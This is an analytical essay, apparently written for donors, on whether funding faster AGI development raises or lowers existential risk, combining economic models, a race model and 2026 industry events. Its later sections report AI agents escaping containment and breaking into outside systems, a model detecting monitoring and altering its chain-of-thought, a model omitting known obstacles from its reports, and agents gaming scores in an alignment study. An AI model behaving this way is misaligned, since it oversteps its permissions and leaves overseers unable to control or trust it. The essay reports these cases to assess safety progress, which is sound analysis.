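Binder's 2021 model addresses that question by assuming that a successful AGI would end all other existential risks. Let b be the yearly background risk of existential catastrophe, and S(t) the chance that humanity survives until year t without AGI. Let q(t) be the chance that AGI turns out well if people launch it in year t. Humanity's overall chance of a good future is then

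P(t) = S(t) × q(t).

Waiting lowers S at the rate b × S, and safety work raises q at some rate q′. The overall chance therefore changes at the rate

P′ = S × (q′ − b × q).

This is positive as long as q′ ÷ q > b, so humanity should wait while the proportional growth rate of the chance of a successful transition exceeds the background risk. Bostrom's 2026 paper applies similar reasoning to people now alive, but it includes every ordinary death in the harm from waiting. Here b includes only events that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, so it is much smaller and the best wait is much longer.

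If the transition risk falls at a steady rate, Bostrom's formula for the best wait applies here too, with m₀ = b and m₁ = 0. Suppose the transition risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The best wait is then about 29 years if the background risk is 0.1% a year, and about 8 years if it is 1% a year.

| Background risk per year | Best wait | Transition risk at launch | Chance of a good future | Chance if launched today |
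|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 29 years | 0.9% | 96% | 80% |
| 1% | 8 years | 8.7% | 84% | 80% |

Slower safety work doesn't always shorten the best wait before launch. If the transition risk falls by only 1% a year, the best wait is 79 years at a background risk of 0.1%, because waiting is relatively safe. At a background risk of 1%, humanity should launch at once.

The model also gives the value of a small speedup. Suppose AGI is about to arrive with a 20% transition risk that is falling by 10% a year, and background risk is 0.1% a year. If AGI comes half a day sooner, humanity avoids half a day of background risk, which raises its chance of a good future by about one in 900,000. But it also loses half a day of safety work, which lowers that chance by about one in 35,000, roughly 26 times as much as the gain.

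This calculation assumes that safety improves with time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the same condition to slowing an AI laboratory. It separates the risk of operating today's models, which builds up every month, from the risk of advancing to a stronger one. Slowing down adds months of the first risk and does not by itself change the second. A delay therefore helps only if safety research during that time removes more risk than the extra months add.

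In Gan's main scenario, a laboratory that puts all its computing into safety research halves the danger of its models every 2.9 months. That is far faster than 10% a year. As a rough illustration, it would cut Binder's 29-year wait to just over two years. But Gan fitted the rate to the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and notes that nobody has measured how much risk safety research removes.

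### Growing out of danger

The strongest long-run case for speed also starts from background risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that people who care about humanity's long-term survival should usually want technology to advance faster. Philip Trammell is an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher who runs an investment fund.

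In their simplest model, the yearly chance of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. Humanity passes through every level, so its total risk depends on how long it spends at each. Suppose one level carries a risk of 0.2% a year. If humanity spends a century there, the chance of catastrophe is about 18%. If technology advances twice as fast, humanity spends 50 years there and the chance is about 9.5%.

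Speed helps in this model only if the danger eventually fades. If it never does, catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed. Stopping wouldn't prevent catastrophe either, because humanity would then stay at a dangerous level forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare this to repeating the past century, with its nuclear standoffs, until one standoff ends in disaster.

They think the danger could fade because rich societies want more safety. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they give up more consumption to reduce risk. The yearly risk rises as dangerous technologies appear, then falls as society spends more on protection. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve. Faster growth shortens the dangerous period by making society rich enough to end it sooner.

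The size of this effect depends, as in Jones's model, on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls, which is measured by γ (gamma). When γ is above 1, each doubling of consumption adds less welfare than the one before. In their main model, humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1, because otherwise the wish for safety grows too slowly. They use 1.5, which they consider a central estimate.

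In their simulation, the risk is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years. Humanity's chance of long-term survival is about 65%. A sudden ten-year advance in all technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, so half a day of progress would add about one in a million. This is close to the gain from avoided background risk in Binder's example, and far smaller than the loss from half a day less safety work.

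Their result also depends on technology advancing as a whole. In one of their examples, people can speed up dangerous technology, but safety policies and tools improve on their own schedule. Speeding up the technology can then reduce the chance of survival from a positive number to zero. Paying for AGI alone is closer to this example than to the main model, unless AGI also speeds up the safety work.

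Another assumption is that the danger comes from having a technology, not from developing it. When Trammell and Aschenbrenner study the danger of development, the effect of speed on total risk depends on ζ (zeta), which measures how steeply the yearly risk rises with speed. At ζ = 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years, so the total risk stays the same. Above 1, going faster increases the total risk.

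Good policy makes speed look safer. If society is already making the best trade-off between consumption and safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as

ζ < 1 + β ÷ (γ − 1),

where β measures how strongly a cut in consumption reduces risk. With their simulation's values of 2 for β and 1.5 for γ, speed would help for any ζ below 5. They warn that this result relies on safety measures that cover several experiments for the price of one. Testing sewage for new diseases works like that, but protective equipment does not, because every laboratory needs its own.

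The assumption of good policy is the most doubtful. In a 2019 online discussion of an earlier version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that the model treats humanity as making one collective decision and leaves out conflict and competition. A country that fears conquest may build dangerous weapons even if it is rich. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reduce or reverse their result, and cite research finding that governments do far too little about existential risk. They also say their argument gives no reason to oppose regulation, since much of the benefit of growth in their model arises because growth brings strict regulation sooner.

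The hopeful version of the model requires γ to be above 1, but a γ that high also makes faster growth less valuable in itself. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) compares a world that builds transformative AI with one that does not, and finds that when extra consumption loses its value this quickly, a planner accepts very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth. A donor who relies on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model therefore has to defend speed mainly as a way to make humanity safer.

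In a newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Web Smith, writing in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), goes too far in inferring that slowing down usually makes civilisation more likely to fail. The safest rate can be above zero and still be slower than the present one. According to a passage Smith quotes, faster growth increases the danger of development if risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. A donor would need to know whether AI is now advancing more slowly than the safest rate, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not show that it is.

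### Clancy's estimate for faster science

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023), Matt Clancy, a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, weighed the benefits of faster research against the danger that many more people could engineer deadly viruses. He compared the world as it is with one that pauses science for a year. The pause leaves people with lower incomes and worse health, but it also delays by a year the start of this danger, a period he calls the "time of perils".

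Clancy took his risk figures from a forecasting tournament with 170 participants. Half were superforecasters, meaning people with a strong record on short-term questions, and half were experts on the risks being forecast. They debated for months and still disagreed widely. He inferred that the experts' estimate of the yearly risk of extinction from engineered viruses was more than 140 times the superforecasters' estimate.

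| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Return on a dollar of science, ignoring extinction | 68 | 48 |
| Yearly chance of extinction in the time of perils | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 |
| Value of the long-run future above which faster science does harm | 19,000 to 91,000 years | 95 to 472 years |

The returns are multiples of the good done by giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The last row gives the value of the long-run future in years of the world's present welfare. Its ranges come from modelling health in two ways.

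Faster science is clearly worthwhile on either forecast if donors ignore the risk of extinction. Otherwise, it depends on which forecast they trust and how much the future is worth. In Clancy's more realistic health model, a year of science is worth only about 2% to 3% of a year of the world's welfare. An extinction risk of 1 in 4,375 cancels that benefit once the future is worth about 95 years of the world's welfare.

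A donor who expects humanity to last a few thousand years at today's level of welfare would therefore favour faster science if they accept the superforecasters' figures and oppose it if they accept the experts'. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. But someone who accepts Bostrom's billion-year future should oppose it on either forecast, because a billion years is far above both limits. Clancy notes that even a one in a trillion chance of settling the galaxy could be enough to outweigh the benefits of faster science.

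That answer could change if the dangerous knowledge is already public. A pause would then no longer delay the time of perils, and faster science would bring benefits without starting that period sooner. The answer could also change if science eventually makes the world safer. The experts put the risk of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity at 0.41% a year between 2030 and 2050, but only 0.13% a year later in the century. If faster science also brought this decline forward, it would shorten the dangerous period, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

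Clancy calculates that a programme that speeds up science by a year must permanently cut the yearly extinction risk by about 2% to make extinction less likely overall. He estimates that a typical year of science cuts it by only 0.26%.

Clancy left AI out of the study, partly because companies drive AI progress, while the programmes he had in mind fund academic science. But AGI might protect people against engineered viruses, so the forecasts he used can serve as the background risk in Binder's model. If such viruses were the only other danger, and transition risk started at 20% and fell by 10% a year, the best wait would be about 43 years under the experts' forecast and 90 years under the superforecasters'. Adding other dangers, such as nuclear war, would shorten both waits.

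### Facts that would favour speed

On the impersonal view, speeding up AGI is a good idea if waiting has almost stopped making it safer. With a transition risk of 20% and a background risk of 0.1% a year, waiting is worthwhile only while the transition risk falls by more than 0.08 percentage points a year. If the background risk is 1% a year, the transition risk must fall by more than 0.8 points a year.

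A very high background risk would also favour speed. If safety work removes 10% of a 20% transition risk each year, humanity should launch AGI at once only if the background risk is above about 2.6% a year, which is 26 times the figure in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. A new danger might raise the risk that high, but speed would help only if AGI arrived in time to prevent the harm. Yudkowsky made this kind of argument about nanotechnology in 2000, and it failed because his forecast was wrong. A donor who makes a similar argument today should be able to name the danger, say when it will arrive and explain how AGI would stop it.

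Speeding up AGI would reduce safety less if safety depended on how far AI research had come instead of how many years had passed. For example, safety researchers might learn most of what they need from studying more capable systems. A gift that produced those systems sooner would then let researchers learn sooner too. If the transition risk were the same whenever AGI arrived, avoiding half a day of background risk would be a real gain, though only of about one in 900,000.

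Even that small gain requires AGI to remove the background risk. If nuclear war and engineered pandemics remained just as likely after AGI arrived, an earlier arrival would not shorten humanity's exposure to them.

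## Judging whether faster development is more dangerous

In the donor's argument, R is how much a gift raises the probability of catastrophe. In models such as Binder's, the rate of safety progress is an input, but to estimate R, a donor has to predict how safety work, competition and oversight would change if AGI came sooner.

Speed adds no transition risk if five conditions hold, and a donor can check each of them at least roughly.

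| Condition | What a donor can check |
|---|---|
| Safety work keeps pace with capability | Whether each new model is easier or harder to monitor and control than the last |
| The money does not intensify a race | Whether the gift narrows the gap between the leading laboratory and its nearest rival |
| The project is more careful than those it overtakes | Whether it has delayed or cancelled a model at its own expense, and whether outsiders can inspect its work |
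| The time saved comes out of the period before AGI, not out of testing | Whether the laboratory sets its testing requirements in advance, and who can stop a release |
| Institutions can respond in time | Whether any public body has the legal power to act before much stronger models arrive |

A gift can fail one condition and still lower the total risk. For example, it might leave less time for safety work but help a careful laboratory overtake a reckless one.

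When a gift brings AGI forward by half a day, the safety work AGI needs keeps pace if the gift also brings that work forward by half a day.

### A model of the race

Competition can raise the risk even if safety research goes well, because a laboratory may skip precautions it knows how to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem.

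Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ (mu), and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 2, the difference between the most and least capable teams possible counts for twice as much as abandoning every precaution.

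The model also includes enmity, e, which measures how much teams differ in what they want. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely whenever the team wins, which happens one time in n if there are n teams. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

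s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, the team chooses complete safety. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, safety is 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. A third team raises the risk to 67%.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with μ = 2.

| What each team knows | Enmity | Risk with 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
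|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 1 | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 42% | 53% | 67% |
| Nobody's capability | 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 0.5 | 19% | 25% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 0.5 | 23% | 32% | 45% |

The risk always falls when teams are less hostile to each other. It is lowest when no team knows how it or its rivals are doing, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to gamble.

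### Funding one more entrant

More teams usually mean more danger. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, adding a third team lowers the risk from 4.7% to 3.1%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. Armstrong and colleagues thought this would rarely justify splitting teams up, and that encouraging them to merge would usually help more.

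AI companies publish test results and hire each other's staff, so today's race is probably closest to the case where everyone's capability is known. The risk then depends only on the gap between the two most capable teams. The leader can be cautious only up to the point where the runner-up would gain by cutting corners, so its level of caution is s = gap ÷ e.

If the gap is 0.5 and e is 1, the risk is 50%. A gift that helps the runner-up narrow the gap to 0.4 raises the risk to 60%, and a gift that helps the leader widen it to 0.6 lowers the risk to 40%. A gift to a team that stays in third place does not change the risk.

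The model therefore gives little reason to fear that a small new laboratory will directly make the race worse, because a laboratory with $1 billion is unlikely to come first or second against companies that spend hundreds of times as much. But the model holds the number of teams and their enmity fixed, whereas a real entrant can provoke others to join or speed up, as OpenAI probably did. And if the new laboratory does find a neglected path to AGI, which is the outcome that would justify the gift, it will become one of the leaders and intensify the race.

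Another assumption of the model is that safety always slows a team down. One commenter in an online discussion titled *ai arms race* suggested that teams would have to be safe in at least some ways for their systems to be effective in the real world. A decision by OpenAI in September 2026 supports this. The company held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Business customers also want a system that does only what they have authorised. This commercial pressure is more useful against everyday failures that customers notice than against rare ones that could be catastrophic.

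### Helping a careful laboratory to lead

Some donors accept that speed is dangerous but would still pay to help a careful laboratory reach AGI first. They expect someone to build AGI soon anyway and would prefer that it be a laboratory that takes precautions.

In the earlier example of a 20% transition risk, losing half a day of safety work adds about one in 35,000 to the risk. To offset this, the gift must raise the chance that the donor's laboratory is first by 0.06 percentage points if that laboratory is five percentage points safer than its rivals, or by 0.3 points if it is only one point safer.

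A gift of $1 billion might achieve that at a laboratory that could not raise the money elsewhere. The donor would also need to know that rivals would not react. If rivals cut their testing enough to raise the overall risk by a hundredth of a percentage point, that would add more than three times as much danger as losing half a day of safety work.

In the race model, a careful leader also needs a large lead to keep the risk low. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.5, enmity is at its highest and the leader takes every possible precaution. The runner-up can then win by taking slightly less than half of those precautions, which leaves a risk of about 50%.

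The leading AI developers appear to have only a small lead. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate by Mozilla, a nonprofit-owned software company, that in September the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. A leading developer that waited much longer than four months for safety reasons could expect to lose its lead, unless others waited too.

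A laboratory's past sacrifices for safety are better evidence of care than its promises. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed work in 2026. But Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that employees at the leading companies feared executives would choose profit over safety. A donor who wants to back the more careful laboratory would need access to its internal records, or a report from someone with that access.

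### Whether safety work is keeping pace

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested escaped the environment built to contain them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had asked them to. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI models also got into computer systems controlled by the Australian and Canadian governments. Anthropic has reported incidents in which its models took unapproved actions on other organisations' systems.

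Another OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot without permission on 20 September, while OpenAI was training it. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown OpenAI expected did not happen, and the run continued for about two and a half more hours. Monitoring worked, but the response was slow, even though the company had spent two months strengthening its safeguards.

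These incidents show that containment has failed several times, but a donor needs comparable tests to judge whether safety is improving from one model to the next. On one of OpenAI's internal tests of computer use, the share of misaligned results fell from 18.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% with GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September.

OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Developers rely on this reasoning, known as the chain of thought, to see what a model is trying to do. Astra sometimes detected that it was being monitored and changed its explanations in response. It still had difficulty hiding its reasoning during complex tasks, so monitoring still has some use.

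The trend continued with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November. According to OpenAI's accompanying report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring.

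Mowshowitz thinks that similar scores mean developers are losing ground, because the tests are becoming less reliable and the models more capable. This slightly overstates the evidence, since similar scores could also mean that behaviour has stayed the same. But if a model can tell when it is being tested, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. A donor should therefore give more weight to whether developers can still monitor their models than to test scores. OpenAI's own reports show that monitoring is getting harder.

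People inside the companies see the same problem in unreleased models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people who knew about the internal debates, and they said the gap between what the models can do and how well anyone can control them was widening. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. The sources were anonymous, and worried employees may be more likely to talk to a reporter, so their views may not be typical.

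### Using AI for safety research

If better AI also speeds up safety research, faster development could offset the risk it adds. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic, is the most detailed test of this idea so far.

Chen and colleagues chose ten known failures, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with them, and obeying harmful requests. For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, proposed ways to retrain a small open model, and shared their results. Each attempt used one processor for about half an hour. The agents could not see the test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. The researchers rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following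 instructions.

The best methods reduced all ten failures, and they worked on a test the agents had never been told about and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety also spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the processor it used for training, while the people received $150 an hour. Starting the agents with a human idea did not improve their results.

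The comparison makes the agents look better than they are. The people had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could try repeatedly. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it was luck.

A smaller experiment came closer to testing the question that matters, whether one AI can make a stronger one safe. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Using only about 2,400 training examples, it raised the early version's alignment score to 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72%. Both scores cover only the ten failures in the study.

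The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, they resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, and none of the cases became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that one that tried harder could manipulate the tests.

The study's main limit is that every failure in it was already known and easy to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research depends on judgements that are hard to check. Even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone, automated researchers could produce a convincing case that the next model is safe, with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then launch a dangerous system, believing it was safe.

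Chen and colleagues also expect automation to help safety research less than capability research, because capability research usually gets quicker feedback. An agent can run dozens of half-hour experiments in two days, but it cannot finish even one if the failure it is studying appears only after an AI has worked on a task for several days.

The study is good evidence that today's AI can do useful safety work, but weaker evidence for speeding up AGI, because the agents ran on models that already existed. To argue for speeding it up, a donor would have to show that a lack of better models is now holding back safety research.

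In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive people or act coherently on their own. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models give researchers plenty to study, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the argument for building more capable models in order to study them was reasonable in 2023 but is much weaker now.

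### Protecting the time for testing

A gift that shortens research does less harm if the laboratory still spends as long on testing, and the pause before deployment is probably worth more than time earlier in development. Events in 2026 show how much companies will do to protect that pause.

OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. It paused again for 11 days after the incident of 20 September and resumed on 1 October. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI will keep its most capable models off the internet during training until it has adequate safeguards. Anthropic delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security and temporarily stopped some tests in which models had internet access, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas*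 (2026). Neither company has announced a general halt.

OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, and released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes separate safety reviews before a model moves from research to use by the company's staff, and before it moves from there to the public. Developers must also write a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases.

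The delays are evidence that a leading company will give up time for safety. But they lasted only days or weeks, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with extra safeguards even though its own tests showed the model was harder to monitor. A donor should ask which test results would have stopped the release. If OpenAI cannot name any, its tests may offer little protection.

Keeping a model inside the company does not remove the danger either. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during training and testing, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A donor should therefore look at a laboratory's precautions during training as well as before release.

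### Overhang

An overhang is a stock of unused computing power or methods that builds up during a delay and allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the delay ends. Advocates of faster development argue that steady progress is safer because people can learn from each new system before the next one arrives.

Suppose the computing power available for training grows fourfold each year. If laboratories stopped training for a year but kept buying chips, they could use four times as much computing power in a single step when they resumed. The pause might gain little time, and researchers would miss the chance to study the systems in between. An 11-day pause would allow an increase in computing power of only about 4%.

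This is a good objection to long pauses that let chip purchases continue, but a much weaker reason to fund acceleration. If AGI arrives half a day sooner, the computing power available to it is about 0.2% smaller. Companies are also using nearly all the chips they can get, so there is no large unused stock for a donor to help use up. A gift for new methods could add to the overhang if laboratories are not ready to use those methods safely.

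Progress can be uneven even without a pause. OpenAI has published figures for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and then a huge improvement by GPT-6.2. Toby Ord suspects that the measurement method produced this pattern, and OpenAI admits that it had little data for the test. If the pattern is real, laboratories that train continuously can still produce sudden jumps.

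Unreleased models create another kind of overhang. According to Mills's sources, OpenAI and Anthropic have models far more powerful than any they have released. If they are right, the public and lawmakers are responding to systems that are already out of date. Faster research widens the gap between released and unreleased models unless releases speed up too.

### Protection against other dangers

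The long-run case for speed depends on AGI protecting people from other dangers, such as engineered viruses, cyberattacks and war. But AI may be making some of these dangers worse.

OpenAI classifies GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on its scale, and "High" for biological and chemical dangers. Developing AGI faster also brings forward the abilities behind these risks. But AI can help defenders too. OpenAI used agents to look for weaknesses in the services connected to its training systems, and they found some in almost every service. OpenAI then patched the weaknesses or reported them to suppliers.

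The donor must therefore be hoping to avert a danger that AI will reduce more than it increases. The donor should also explain why the protection requires AGI, since the agents that found those weaknesses were not AGI.

### Calls to slow down

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei asked the AI industry to slow its improvement of models. The essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter in which employees of AI companies had called for a slower pace. Amodei argued that AI was advancing much faster because it had begun to help build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of agents would do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

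He does not want training to stop. He proposes that independent evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments then try to reach a global agreement. Anthropic has committed to the first step. The evaluators would also give donors an outside check on whether a laboratory is careful, which donors now lack.

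OpenAI moved in the same direction in November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed that companies agree on a limit, based partly on perplexity, and not cross it until they can monitor their models better. He warned that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027, faster than monitoring improves. On 30 November OpenAI went further and called for limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common rules.

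Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply. Mowshowitz notes that Pachocki's measure covers only the first stage of training, and so misses at least half of what makes a model capable. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). Each piece is then easier to predict, so Anthropic would appear closer to a shared limit than it was.

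In the race model, publishing such figures makes the race more dangerous because each team learns how close its rivals are. But the teams in that model cannot make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach. Shared measurements could therefore still reduce the risk if companies used them to enforce a common limit.

### Whether institutions can respond in time

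Some binding rules already apply to the companies that build the most advanced models. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. The companies' joint commitments, however, are voluntary. In September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, so nobody can use it to stop a training run.

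Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI. The Democrats made large gains in the November elections, and according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, the new Congress will probably scrutinize AI more closely and try again to pass safety rules. Proposals already include a ban on superintelligence and 20-year prison terms for developing it. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that Senator Brian Schatz called waiting until next year "absolutely indefensible."

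Amodei's six to 12 months end between March and September 2027, and Pachocki's warning also concerns 2027. That leaves little time for a new law to pass a divided government and create an authority with the staff to enforce it. Even if both men are a year too early, donors cannot now be confident that institutions will be ready.

### Arguments against slowing down

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns. Companies may well be able to judge when to wait, but in the race model, teams that each make a sensible choice for themselves together create a serious danger. One company's restraint is therefore not a good argument against common rules.

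Jensen Huang, a co-founder of the chip-maker Nvidia, called the fears a distraction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. He accepted that laboratories would have to shut down if their models proved unsafe, but thought the threat of civil and criminal liability already gave them a strong reason to be careful. Liability works best when someone survives to sue and the company can afford to pay, so it gives much less protection against the catastrophes that matter most to this decision.

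Critics also suspect the companies that ask for limits. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many of the safety concerns were genuine. But he noted that OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper rivals, many of them Chinese, and that strict rules could protect the two companies. This is a reason to examine the details of any rule they propose. But commercial motives don't explain the incidents, which embarrassed the companies that reported them, or the warnings from employees, who would lose money if their companies slowed down. Nvidia and Meta also have commercial reasons to oppose limits.

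Goertzel objects to slowing down for a different reason. He wants many open projects to develop AGI quickly, so that no company or government can control it. In the race model, this would add teams but might also reduce enmity, because a team has less to fear from a rival that shares its results. When nobody knows anyone's capability, the risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity, so going from five teams to 50 would be safer only if enmity fell by more than 90%. The model leaves out Goertzel's greatest worry, that a single owner might use a safe AGI against everyone else. But 50 capable teams would also find it much harder to agree on a pause if one of them discovered a serious problem.

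## Choosing what to fund and on what terms

How much danger a gift adds depends largely on what it buys. Goertzel would pay for many open AGI projects, but a donor can also speed up work that does little to bring AGI closer, or attach conditions to work that does bring it closer. Donors have four main options.

| What the gift speeds up | What it adds to capability | What it adds to safety | Who else would pay |
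|---|---|---|---|
| General capability research | Steady progress, of which the gift is a tiny share | Little, unless safety researchers lack good enough models to study | AI companies and their investors |
| A neglected approach to AGI | Usually nothing, occasionally a great deal | Depends on whether the new design is easier to control | A few philanthropists and some investors |
| Safety research | Some, when it makes models more useful | A lot, if it solves problems that AGI will have | AI companies, governments and foundations |
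| Protective and scientific uses of existing AI | Little | Reduces other dangers and some of those from AI | Companies, where there are paying customers |

General capability research is the weakest choice, because companies already pay for nearly all of it and $1 billion would bring AGI forward by a few days at best. A donor who still wants to speed up AGI has a better chance with an approach that companies neglect. The Astera Institute is trying this on a large scale.

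### The Astera Institute's brain-inspired AGI

Jed McCaleb, who founded the cryptocurrency projects Ripple and Stellar, set up Astera in 2020 with his spouse, the biologist Seemay Chou. In *Pledge letter*, Chou and McCaleb (2025) promised to give away most of their wealth and to support ideas that neither markets nor governments will fund.

McCaleb has committed more than $1 billion over the coming decade to AGI modelled on the brain (McCaleb, 2026, *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*). Dileep George, who co-founded the AI companies Numenta and Vicarious, joined Astera from Google DeepMind to lead the work. Astera is also putting more than $600 million over a decade into neuroscience under Doris Tsao, who studies how the brain recognises faces and objects.

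Forbes estimated McCaleb's fortune at $3.9 billion (*This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint*, reposted by QOSHE, 2026), and the two programmes together would take about 40% of it. George hoped to have 30 researchers by the end of 2026. The AGI budget averages $100 million a year, or more than $3 million per researcher, which leaves plenty for computing.

Tsao's team will record brain activity while animals look at things and perform simple tasks. They suspect that the brain builds its picture of the world from basic units and rules for combining them, much as a language does. To test this, the team will induce patterns of activity in the brain and see whether they change perception as predicted. George's team will try to build AI on the same principles, and its results should suggest new experiments.

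McCaleb gives two reasons for the programme. The first is that today's systems cannot plan well over long periods, learn continuously, learn from a handful of examples or cope with situations very unlike their training. The second is that nobody can reliably explain their decisions or make sure their goals stay aligned with human values. He thinks companies have concentrated on one design, the transformer, and may be perfecting it while better ones go unexplored.

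The approach used to get more attention. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* says that DeepMind's chief executive used to give talks on building AGI through neuroscience. By about 2020, many researchers had concluded that simple methods with enormous computing power did better than hand-crafted ones, including those inspired by the brain. A donor could take this as a sign that the field gave up on the idea too early, or that it tried the idea and found something better.

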